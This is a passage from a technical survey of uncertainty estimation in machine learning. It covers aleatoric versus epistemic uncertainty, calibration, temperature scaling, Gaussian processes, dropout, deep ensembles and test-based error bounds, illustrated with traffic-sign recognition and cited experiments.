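New data can even turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. In another of Young's examples, the task is to predict the second of two independent coin flips. Knowing the first doesn't help, so the uncertainty about the second is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports that the flips match. Knowing the first would now reveal the second, so all the uncertainty about the second has become epistemic, although the total is still one bit.

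Developers can change the model as well as the data. If a network is too small to distinguish a 30 from an 80, a larger network will help but more photographs won't. The ICLR Blogposts article reports that some researchers count the resulting errors as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes them within the chosen type of model, and others count them as epistemic, because a better type of model would remove them.

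Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that two categories cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. Sale and colleagues, whom Alamri and colleagues quote, defend the distinction and attribute its apparent failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Both positions are compatible with Young's result, as long as anyone who calls uncertainty reducible also states what may change: the amount of data, the source of the data, the type of model or the inputs.

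### Why the inputs matter

Gruber and colleagues point out that someone who measured a die's starting position and every movement could in principle predict the result, even though a die roll is the standard example of pure chance. The uncertainty is aleatoric only for an observer without those measurements. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that is irreducible only in practice from the fundamental kind that is part of a physical theory itself. Only the practical kind matters for road signs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and the inputs.

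*JUCAL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that more examples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measurements per example reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if a speed-limit sign is blurred in one video frame, 30 and 80 may be equally likely however good the model is, but adding the previous frame as a second measurement may make the answer obvious. Extra measurements can also raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn.

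Gruber and colleagues describe the effect of a missing variable $Z$ with a standard formula for variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x, Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, Z] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\big)^2\big]$$

All expectations are conditional on $x$. The left side is the aleatoric uncertainty when $Z$ is unknown. On the right, the first term is the uncertainty that would remain on average if $Z$ were known, and the second is the uncertainty due to not knowing $Z$, which someone who could measure $Z$ would call epistemic.

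A missing variable can also make a model too confident in particular cases. Suppose 95% of dirty signs with a certain appearance show 50 km/h. One in ten of these signs stands at roadworks, where only half show 50 km/h, while all the signs elsewhere do. A model that sees only the image is right to give 50 km/h a probability of 95%, which is an entropy of 0.29 bits. If its input also included whether the sign was at roadworks, the average entropy would fall to 0.10 bits, but the entropy at roadworks would rise to 1 bit. The 95% is therefore correct on average but much too high at roadworks.

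### Uncertainty from an incomplete prompt

A language model can often obtain missing input by asking for it. If a user types "Who won the race?", the model could ask which race. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the uncertainty that such a question would remove. Let $Z$ be what the user actually means. In its entropy form, their decomposition is

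$$H(Y) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid Z, \theta)}_{\text{residual aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y; Z \mid \theta)}_{\text{specification}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where all terms are for the given prompt and the first is an average over meanings and models. The usual decomposition merges the residual and specification terms into one aleatoric term. "Specification" here refers to how completely the user states the input, not to specification by examples.

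Asking the user reduces specification uncertainty, and improving the model reduces epistemic uncertainty. Neither reduces residual uncertainty, so the model can avoid that risk only by abstaining. Suppose a user asks for the winner of a race and is equally likely to mean either of two races, and the model has learned that Anna won one and Ben the other. The full bit of uncertainty is then specification uncertainty. If the user clearly means a single race tomorrow in which Anna and Ben have equal chances, the full bit is residual, and asking the user would not reduce it.

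In both situations the best answer is 50/50, so telling them apart requires a model of what users might mean as well as records of prompts and correct answers. Vashurin and colleagues had a large language model write five possible clarifications of each question and then compared how the answers varied between clarifications and between models.

The specification term was tested on whether it could identify incomplete questions. One data set paired 1,000 questions about a text passage with copies whose passages had the key information removed. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen incomplete question gets a higher uncertainty value than a randomly chosen complete one, so 0.5 is chance. The specification term scored 0.77 to 0.79, and the other two terms scored 0.52 to 0.58. On general knowledge questions, some with one possible reading and some with several, the specification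 term scored 0.60 to 0.67, while the ordinary total uncertainty, calculated without clarifications, stayed at chance.

But the ordinary total did nearly as well on the damaged passages, scoring 0.73 to 0.78, so the new term was clearly better only on the ambiguous questions. For detecting wrong answers to complete text questions, the residual term was the best of the three in all but one case, but the ordinary total beat it every time. The new term therefore helps a system decide whether to ask for clarification, but is much less helpful for deciding whether its answer is right. It also underestimates the uncertainty if the model that writes the clarifications overlooks a likely meaning.

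The same method works for images with missing parts. Vashurin and colleagues covered 10% or 30% of a photograph with grey patches and had an image generator fill the gaps in five ways. The specification term distinguished heavy from light masking with scores of 0.66 and 0.69 on two data sets, while the ordinary measures scored at most 0.58. A road sign behind a branch is a similar case, but the car can't ask anyone for the missing information and must drive closer for a clearer view.

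### Model fit, data quality and scope compliance

Categories that change with the choice of model and inputs may be hard for engineers to use when deciding what to test and monitor. In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer proposed classifying uncertainty by its source instead, in three layers that add to one another.

*Model fit* covers uncertainty from the limits of the learned model when it receives good data within its intended scope. Developers usually measure it by the error rate on held-out examples. *Data quality* covers the additional uncertainty from inputs recorded in poor conditions, such as bad light or poor focus. Developers can estimate it by recording these conditions in the test data and comparing error rates. *Scope compliance* covers uncertainty from using the model outside its intended scope, which a system can partly check for by monitoring properties such as its location.

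The table applies both classifications to the same errors, using Young's subdivision of epistemic uncertainty.

| Why the recogniser misreads a sign | Source | Kind | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign is rare and has few training examples | Model fit | Epistemic, sample-reducible | More data from the same source |
| The sign is far away, with too few pixels to tell 30 from 80 | Model fit, if such images are in the clean test data | Aleatoric | A closer frame |
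| Dirt on the lens hides the number | Data quality | Aleatoric | A clean lens |
| Thin snow covers a number that people can still read, and no training image had snow | Data quality | Epistemic, mostly mechanism-reducible | Photographs taken in snow |
| The authorities changed the sign's design after the data were collected | Scope compliance | Epistemic, mechanism-reducible | Photographs of the new design |
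| The sign is American and matches none of the 43 classes | Scope compliance | Neither | Abstention |

Model fit and data quality each include both aleatoric and epistemic errors. Kläs acknowledges this for model fit, where part of the error is irreducible and the rest depends on the training data and model type. Engineers therefore can't tell from a low error rate in good conditions how much further improvement is possible, or from a high error rate in bad weather whether to buy a better camera or collect more photographs. Conversely, mechanism-reducible uncertainty occurs under both data quality and scope compliance. Both cases require different data, but engineers would look for the problem in different places.

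The American sign fits neither kind because the entropy formula divides all the probability among the 43 classes, on the assumption that one of them is right. Doubt about which country the car is in could count as epistemic, but the formula measures only doubt about which of the 43 classes is correct.

The borders between the engineering categories are also unclear. Snow seems to belong under data quality because it is a poor recording condition. If a recogniser is meant for all seasons and its test data contain no winter, the data also fail to represent the intended scope, which Kläs discusses under scope compliance. The classification is most useful when developers have written down the scope and recorded the conditions of each test image, because they can then at least measure how much uncertainty each layer adds.

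### Faulty labels and missing data

Both classifications say little about how people produced the training data. Gruber and colleagues treat this as a source of uncertainty in its own right. They start from a standard result for models that predict a number, such as the distance to a sign. If $\hat y$ is the prediction of a model trained on a random data set, the expected squared error at input $x$ is

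$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) + \mathrm{bias}(\hat y \mid x)^2$$

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much predictions vary between training sets, which usually shrinks as the sets grow. The third is the systematic error that remains after averaging over training sets, which more data does not necessarily reduce. Some researchers ignore this error for neural networks because such networks can represent almost any function. Gruber and colleagues object that a flexible model trained on faulty data learns the faults.

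Whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total depends on the measure. If random variation has a standard deviation of 3 metres and independent estimation error has one of 4 metres, the variances add up to 25 square metres, but the combined standard deviation is 5 metres rather than 7.

Wrong labels show how a systematic error can survive any amount of data. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sign is a speed limit. For a yes-or-no question like this,

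$$P(\text{label yes} \mid x) = P(\text{truly yes} \mid x) + P(\text{false yes} \mid x) - P(\text{false no} \mid x)$$

Suppose 10% of the images with a certain appearance show speed limit signs, and labellers mislabel 5% of those images and 5% of the rest. The share labelled "yes" is then $0.10 + 0.045 - 0.005 = 0.14$, so a perfect learner with unlimited data would output a probability of 14% instead of 10%. These random errors cancel out only if exactly half the images show speed limit signs. A held-out test labelled by the same people wouldn't reveal the problem, because 14% of its labels for such images would also be "yes".

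Labellers can also differ systematically. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts from different institutes assigned the same code to a person's occupation in 57% of cases, while two experts from the same institute agreed in about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's labels would also learn that institute's labelling habits. Knowing who labelled an example may help to judge how reliable the label is, but ordinary training will ignore this information if it doesn't help to predict the answer. Kläs makes a similar point about image resolution, which indicates how far to trust a model's output but doesn't help to identify a sign.

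Finally, some examples never reach the training set. If labellers skip images they can't read, the model learns only from the readable ones. Suppose half of the blurred images of one type show 30 and half show 80, and labellers label 90% of the 30s but only 60% of the 80s. In the resulting data, 60% of these images show 30, and a model trained on them will be too confident that such images show 30. Collecting more images in the same way wouldn't correct this. The developers would have to find out what the skipped images showed, for example by returning to the signs.

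## Estimating uncertainty from the model itself

A sign recogniser gives a probability with every answer, so the easiest way to estimate its uncertainty is to read that number. If the best answer has a probability of only 40%, the car could wait for a closer frame. But the number can be badly wrong for unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have developed other estimates. Most measure how much the output could have varied with the model still fitting the training data. These estimates need their own assumptions about inputs unlike the training data.

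### High probabilities far from the data

*JUCAL* notes that softmax probabilities tend to stay too high far from the training data. A classifier with a single input shows how this happens. Suppose it decides whether a sign is red or blue from a colour measurement $x$, which lies between −2 (clearly blue) and 2 (clearly red) in every training image. With two classes, softmax reduces to

$$p(\text{red}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

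and suppose that training sets $w$ to 2. A clearly red sign with $x = 2$ then gets a probability of 98.2%. If a camera fault produces $x = 10$, the probability is 99.9999998%, although no training image came anywhere near that value.

The formula depends on an input's distance from the border between red and blue, not its distance from the data. Many neural networks have the same property. They are usually built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, when an input moves away from the data in a straight line, the scores eventually change at a constant rate. The gap between the highest score and the others then usually keeps growing, and the probability of the highest-scoring class approaches 100%.

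### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. About 90% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90% should be correct. If a sign recogniser makes 1,000 predictions at 90% and 820 are right, it is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

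$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the test consists only of the 1,000 predictions above, the ECE is 0.08. If it also includes 1,000 predictions made with 60% confidence, of which 600 are right, the ECE falls to 0.04.

The choice of bins can hide errors. Suppose 500 predictions at 82% are right 92% of the time, and 500 predictions at 98% are right 88% of the time. In one wide bin, both the average probability and the accuracy are 90%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each group, it is 0.10. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the measure is sensitive to small test sets. They mention an alternative, the Brier score, which averages the squared differences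 between probabilities and outcomes and needs no bins.

Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. Suppose a recogniser ignored the image and always gave each of the 43 signs a probability equal to its frequency. It would be perfectly calibrated on data with those frequencies, but it couldn't tell one sign from another.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number $T$ before applying softmax:

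$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability and one below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, a probability of 90% corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, and 82% to a difference of 1.52. A temperature of $2.20/1.52 \approx 1.45$ would therefore correct the 1,000 predictions above. It would also lower every 99% prediction to 96%, whether or not it was overconfident.

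Dividing by a constant does little for the camera fault. With $T = 1.45$, the probability at $x = 10$ is still above 99.999%.

Temperature scaling often works very well on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older and three newer image networks on ImageNet. The newer networks were underconfident, whereas older ones are usually found to be overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one newer network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016.

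Temperature scaling can also make the probabilities less accurate. Hekler and colleagues found that artificial damage to the images made the newer networks' uncorrected probabilities more accurate, because the networks' falling accuracy offset some of their underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence in advance by raising the probabilities, which are then too high for damaged images. For the EVA network, it increased the ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest.

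*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks for satellite images, and a temperature fitted to clear images left the ECE under cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400. Other corrections may do better. The calibration method in *TrustMix* (2026) also uses only familiar data, and it had the lowest or joint lowest ECE on heavily damaged versions of three image collections, though its log loss was not always the best. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a few images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped single networks under shift.

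### Error bars in a gap between two measurements

A Gaussian process makes the assumptions behind an uncertainty estimate easy to see. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. Before any data arrive, this distribution is the prior. Measurements then narrow it. The remaining variance at a new input $x_*$ is

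$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top \big(K + \sigma_n^2 I\big)^{-1} k_*$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between the measured inputs, $k_*$ holds those between the measured inputs and the new one, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose engineers want to know the error of a camera's distance estimate. They test it precisely at 10 and 50 metres and find no error at either distance. Their prior is that the error has a standard deviation of 1 metre at any distance, and that errors at distances $x$ and $x'$ are related by

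$$k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

The length $\ell$ determines how quickly the error can change. The table compares two choices.

| | $\ell$ = 10 metres | $\ell$ = 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the errors at 10 and 30 metres | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Predicted error at 30 metres | 0 | 0 |
| 95% error bar at 10 and 50 metres | ±0 m | ±0 m |
| 95% error bar at 30 metres | ±1.92 m | ±0.34 m |
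| 95% error bar at 200 metres | ±1.96 m | ±1.96 m |

Both priors fit the measurements exactly and make the same prediction at 30 metres, but one error bar there is more than five times as wide as the other. The data barely help to choose between the priors, since two errors of zero are only about 1.26 times as likely under the smoother one. At 200 metres, each error bar has the width its prior gave it before any measurements.

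For a given kernel, the variance formula uses the positions of the measurements but not the measured values. The width of an error bar in a gap between measurements therefore comes from an inductive bias, just as the prediction does.

The choice of kernel has large effects in real applications too. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) used Gaussian processes to predict the wear of a ship's turbine at higher speeds than those in the training data. With a common smooth kernel, the 95% intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the range of the data. When they instead chose the kernel by its performance at familiar speeds, the intervals contained only 80% of the true values. The same selection method helped in predicting the heating needs of buildings with more glass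 than any in the training data, where it raised coverage, the share of true values inside the intervals, from 8% to 48%. Performance on familiar data did not indicate which kernel would work beyond it.

Exact Gaussian processes also take a lot of computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data multiplies that time by eight.

### Averaging over a network's weights

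A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea to weights. It starts with a prior over all possible weights $w$, and the training data $D$ turn this into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If plausible weights give different outputs for an input, the average is spread over several answers. In the colour example, suppose the posterior for $w$ is a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. At $x = 10$, the averaged probability of red is about 97.5%. It never exceeds 97.7%, however large $x$ gets, because $w$ has a 2.3% chance of being negative. This is much more sensible than 99.9999998%, but still high for an input unlike anything in the data.

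Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for real networks. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that simulation methods that draw sample weights from the posterior come closest, but they require a lot of computation. Variational inference, which requires less, approximates the posterior by giving each weight its own bell curve. This doubles the number of values to train. The approximation usually covers only one group of similar solutions, although a large network has many different solutions that fit the data.

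The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a bell curve around its weights, narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly raise the loss and wide where it would not. Developers often do this only for the last layer, which takes little computing and no retraining. This version treats the features from the earlier layers as certain, so if those layers extract the same features from a snow-covered 80 as from a clear 30, the last layer cannot distinguish the two.

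Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, derive closely related estimates from ordinary linear regression. For a straight line through the origin, fitted to inputs $x_i$ with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the prediction at $x$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 x^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

With 100 measurements at $x = 1$ and a noise standard deviation of 1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at $x = 1$ and of 1 at $x = 10$. The error bar grows with distance, as it should, but it covers only uncertainty about the slope. It doesn't account for the possibility that the true relation bends, for example at $x = 5$.

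Nodet and George extend the calculation to neural networks by treating the output as linear in small changes to the weights. They use two versions. One assumes equal noise everywhere and gives high uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. The other uses the model's error on each training example and gives high uncertainty where the labels are noisy. On Californian house prices, the two versions gave high uncertainty for different districts, which could help developers decide whether to collect more examples or better measurements.

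### Monte Carlo dropout

In Monte Carlo dropout, developers keep disabling random units after training, run the same image through the network many times and treat the variation between the answers as uncertainty. Training takes no extra computing, but 100 runs take 100 times as much as one. Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, showed that one can interpret it as approximate Bayesian inference.

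The dropout rate has a direct effect on the result. Take one output unit that adds up signals $h_i$ with weights $w_i$, and suppose each signal is dropped with probability $q$ and the rest are scaled up to compensate. The variance of the output is

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2 h_i^2$$

With the same weights, raising the rate from 10% to 50% triples the standard deviation. The number of training examples isn't in the formula, so it can affect the standard deviation only through the weights. Developers usually choose the rate for accuracy, so they have no particular reason to expect it to produce the right amount of uncertainty as well. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data.

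### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is several networks, often five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities, and the disagreement between the networks is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the average variance plus the variance of the means. If two networks predict distances of 20 and 26 metres to a sign, each with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the total variance is $16 + 9 = 25$, so the standard deviation is 5 metres.

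Training, storing and running five networks takes five times the compute and storage of one. The method assumes that independently trained networks will differ where the data don't determine the answer. They often do, because they end up at quite different solutions, but shared inductive biases can make them give the same wrong answer.

How much the networks disagree depends on training settings that developers choose for other reasons. *JUCAL* lists the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty on large weights, among others. Training each network on a different random sample of the data should also make them disagree more than training them all on the full set.

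A single temperature can't correct this, because it raises or lowers all uncertainty together. An ensemble might be slightly underconfident on familiar inputs but overconfident elsewhere. *JUCAL* therefore uses two constants. If $f_m(x)$ are the scores from network $m$ and $\bar f(x)$ is their average over the networks, the adjusted scores are

$$\frac{\bar f(x) + c_2\,\big(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\big)}{c_1}$$

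Here $c_1$ works like a temperature and $c_2$ scales the disagreement between the networks. Where the networks agree, changing $c_2$ has little effect. In tests on text classification, an ensemble of five with this correction sometimes did better than temperature-scaled ensembles of up to 50. Developers still choose both constants using familiar data, so they have to assume that the disagreement needs the same scaling on unfamiliar data.

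### Measuring distance inside a network

Some methods run one network once to estimate how far an input is from the training data. They compare features, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from an image. One method measures the distance from an image's features to the typical features of each class. Another, called SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

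Ordinary networks can give very different images nearly the same features, because training favors discarding information that doesn't help predict the labels. Distance-aware methods therefore restrict the layers so that the distance between features roughly matches the distance between inputs. They also assume that distance between inputs corresponds to what matters for the task. That assumption can fail, since a harmless change of lighting may put an image far from the original, while a small sticker that turns a 3 into an 8 may leave it close.

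Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods, though they cite evidence that estimates of this general type are sensitive to architecture and training choices. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

### Evidential networks and what the loss rewards

An evidential network is designed to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. For each class $k$, it produces a positive number $\alpha_k$ instead of a probability. The probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of these numbers over all classes, and a larger sum represents more evidence. For a speed-limit sign that could be a 30 or an 80, the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each class a probability of 50%, but (1, 1) represents no evidence, while (50, 50) represents plenty of evidence that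 such signs are equally often one or the other.

This takes only one run, but the training labels don't show which of the two outputs, (1, 1) or (50, 50), is right. Both give each label a probability of 0.5, and the ordinary log loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for both. A common alternative treats the outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over probabilities and averages the log loss over that distribution. If half of the labels are 30 and half are 80, this loss is 1 for (1, 1) and 0.698 for (50, 50), and it approaches 0.693 as the numbers grow. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the model towards outputs that represent unlimited evidence, whether the training set contains ten such images or a million.

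Developers counteract this by adding a penalty on large amounts of evidence, but the strength of the penalty affects the reported uncertainty. Young cites a more general proof by Bengs and colleagues (2022) that minimising a loss does not push a model towards faithful estimates of its epistemic uncertainty.

Two common methods give the network information that labels alone don't provide. Prior networks also train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, which have to resemble those that occur in use. Posterior networks estimate how densely the training data cover each region of the feature space, so they rely on distances between features.

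### Comparisons under shifted data

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several of these methods on artificially damaged images and other shifted data. Deep ensembles generally did best, which helped make them the standard for comparison. Newer experiments mostly confirm this result for image classification, but also show how much error remains.

BatchEnsemble is a type of ensemble that needs fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a small standard network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They repeated each method with five random seeds and tested it on ordinary images and on images with the heaviest level of artificial damage.

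| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, ordinary | Accuracy, damaged | ECE, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest calibration error in both tests, but its error was about 30 times as high on damaged images as on ordinary ones. If it was overconfident throughout, it gave its answers on damaged images an average probability of about 78%, though only 57.5% were right. A user who had seen results only for ordinary images would have expected almost perfect calibration on damaged ones too.

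BatchEnsemble barely outperformed a single network because its members were nearly identical. But *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that it matched or beat deep ensembles on some shifted tabular data. Zamyatin and colleagues also note that earlier, more favourable results came from larger networks trained for longer, so its value probably depends on the network and the data.

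Artificial damage may not represent real changes. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. On both familiar and shifted data, ensembles were better calibrated than single models, and models fine-tuned from large, broadly pretrained networks were better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results. Methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data.

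The advantage of ensembles is less clear for numerical predictions. Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, with five random seeds each. They compared a random split of familiar data with a "hard shift", such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data, or predicting readings from an air-quality sensor in its first winter. The table shows averages for 95% intervals.

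| Method | Coverage, familiar data | Coverage, hard shift | Interval width under hard shift, as a share of the data's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian network (variational) | 96% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 60% | 41% |

The Gaussian process's intervals covered the most true values under hard shift, but they were also the widest. On the air-quality data, where the inputs looked familiar but their relation to the true values had changed, the Gaussian process did worse than the other methods. Lawal and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the methods when they used a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses. With only seven data sets, they could have missed a modest difference.

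The heating example shows how differently the methods extrapolate. At a level of glazing above any in the training data, the average heating load was 25.4 kWh per square metre. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The Gaussian process predicted 21.9, because its predictions return towards its prior average away from the data, but it widened its error bar. A method based on decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned for the highest level of glazing in the training data, and its intervals contained only 2% of the true values.

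The same estimator can also respond differently in different networks. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on unusual images, including tattoos of the objects. Detection scores fell by about 76% for Faster R-CNN and 69% for RT-DETRx. The entropy of the predictions nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN, from 0.80 to 1.57, but hardly changed for RT-DETRx. A warning threshold on entropy could therefore work for Faster R-CNN but not for RT-DETRx.

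### What disagreement within an ensemble measures

Developers usually interpret disagreement within an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that it can differ from epistemic uncertainty in both directions.

Disagreement between networks can vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. Young returns to the example in which labels outside the training data match a hidden value 90% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If several networks learn from many simulated cases, half with each hidden value, the prediction with the lowest loss is 50%, so with enough training every network will output 50%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks this way and repeated the experiment ten times. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits.

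To represent the uncertainty correctly, half of the networks would have to predict 10% and the other half 90%. Ordinary training removes this difference because each network gets a lower loss by predicting 50%. The average prediction and the total uncertainty of 1 bit are still correct, so a system that abstains whenever total uncertainty is high would still abstain. But developers who checked whether the networks disagree would find that they don't, and would wrongly conclude that the labels are pure chance and that no further data could help.

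This result applies to networks trained across many simulated tasks. A sign recogniser trained once on a fixed data set is closer to Young's other case, in which many different sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. In the earlier model with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the single example $(1,1)$, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights. If the starting weights are random with standard deviation $\alpha$, the predictions for the new input $(1,0)$ have a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt{2}$. This is 0.07 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 7.1 for $\alpha = 10$, even though the data are the same and the fit is perfect in both cases.

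For linear models with more weights than examples, the general formula for the variance of the ensemble's predictions at $x_*$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x_* \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x_*$ is the part of the new input that the examples provide no information about. If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x_* \rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. Young checked this with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. The formula matched the results with a median error of 1.9%, and the ensemble's variance was correct only when $\alpha$ happened to equal $\tau$.

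However, because the error is the same factor for every input, such an ensemble would still rank inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. Lawal and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Under hard shift, the width of the deep ensemble's intervals had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its errors, even though the intervals contained only 60% of the true values. The networks' predictions tended to differ more where the errors were larger, but the intervals were still too narrow. Developers might be able to correct this by rescaling the intervals if they had some labelled data from the new conditions.

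Real ensembles fall between Young's two cases, and the experiments were small and artificial, so they don't show how large the errors are for a typical image network. One remedy is to draw a set of weights from a prior for each network and penalise the network for moving away from them. The disagreement among the networks then approximates a Bayesian posterior, but its size depends on the prior, as it did for the camera's distance error.

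### The practical case for ensembles

Much of an ensemble's practical value comes from averaging its members' predictions, which works even when their disagreement is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), three large image networks together reached 82.19% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.67% for one. Developers can use ensembling with nearly any network without changing how they train it.

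Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from poor calibration in the single networks they were compared with. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work in which the lead narrowed once the single networks were calibrated, and other work that recovered much of the benefit with less computation. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a less computationally demanding ensemble made from parts of one network averaged 56.5% accuracy on damaged ImageNet images, compared with 57.1% for a full deep ensemble. The smaller ensemble did slightly better than the full one at the two heaviest levels of damage. For developers with enough computing power to use a full ensemble, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating each network before averaging rather than calibrating the average.

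The best method also depends on what people will use the estimate for. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, using images that many people had labelled. With about 50 labels per CIFAR-10 image, they could estimate how much of a model's expected error on each image was avoidable, meaning that a perfect model would not have made it. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified this avoidable error, and again by how well the estimates detected images from other collections. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for similar collections and 0.04 for very different ones.

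The ranking by avoidable error agreed much better (0.96) with a ranking by how well the estimates identified images to abstain on. Neither ranking predicted well which method would choose the most useful images for people to label next. In further experiments, even choosing images by their true avoidable error generally worked worse than using standard scores such as entropy, because labeling one unusual image can correct a large error on it without improving the model much elsewhere.

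## Error bounds and prediction sets from held-out data

Developers can also estimate uncertainty by counting a model's mistakes on held-out data, without relying on anything inside the model. The resulting guarantees hold no matter how poor the model's own probabilities are, but like the finite-class bound, they cover only an average over inputs from one source.

### The bound from a test

Suppose a sign recogniser classifies 3,000 test images without a mistake. Its true error rate $p$, the probability that it misreads a new image from the same source, could still be above zero. If the images are independent, the probability of making no mistakes is $(1-p)^{3000}$. This is just under 5% for $p = 0.1\%$ and smaller for larger $p$. A recogniser with an error rate of 0.1% or more would therefore make at least one mistake in over 95% of such tests. In this sense, the test supports an error rate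 below 0.1% at 95% confidence.

For $n$ cases without a mistake, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the upper bound

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A bound ten times lower takes ten times as many cases. Higher confidence costs less: going from 95% to 99.99% raises the 3,000 images to about 9,200.

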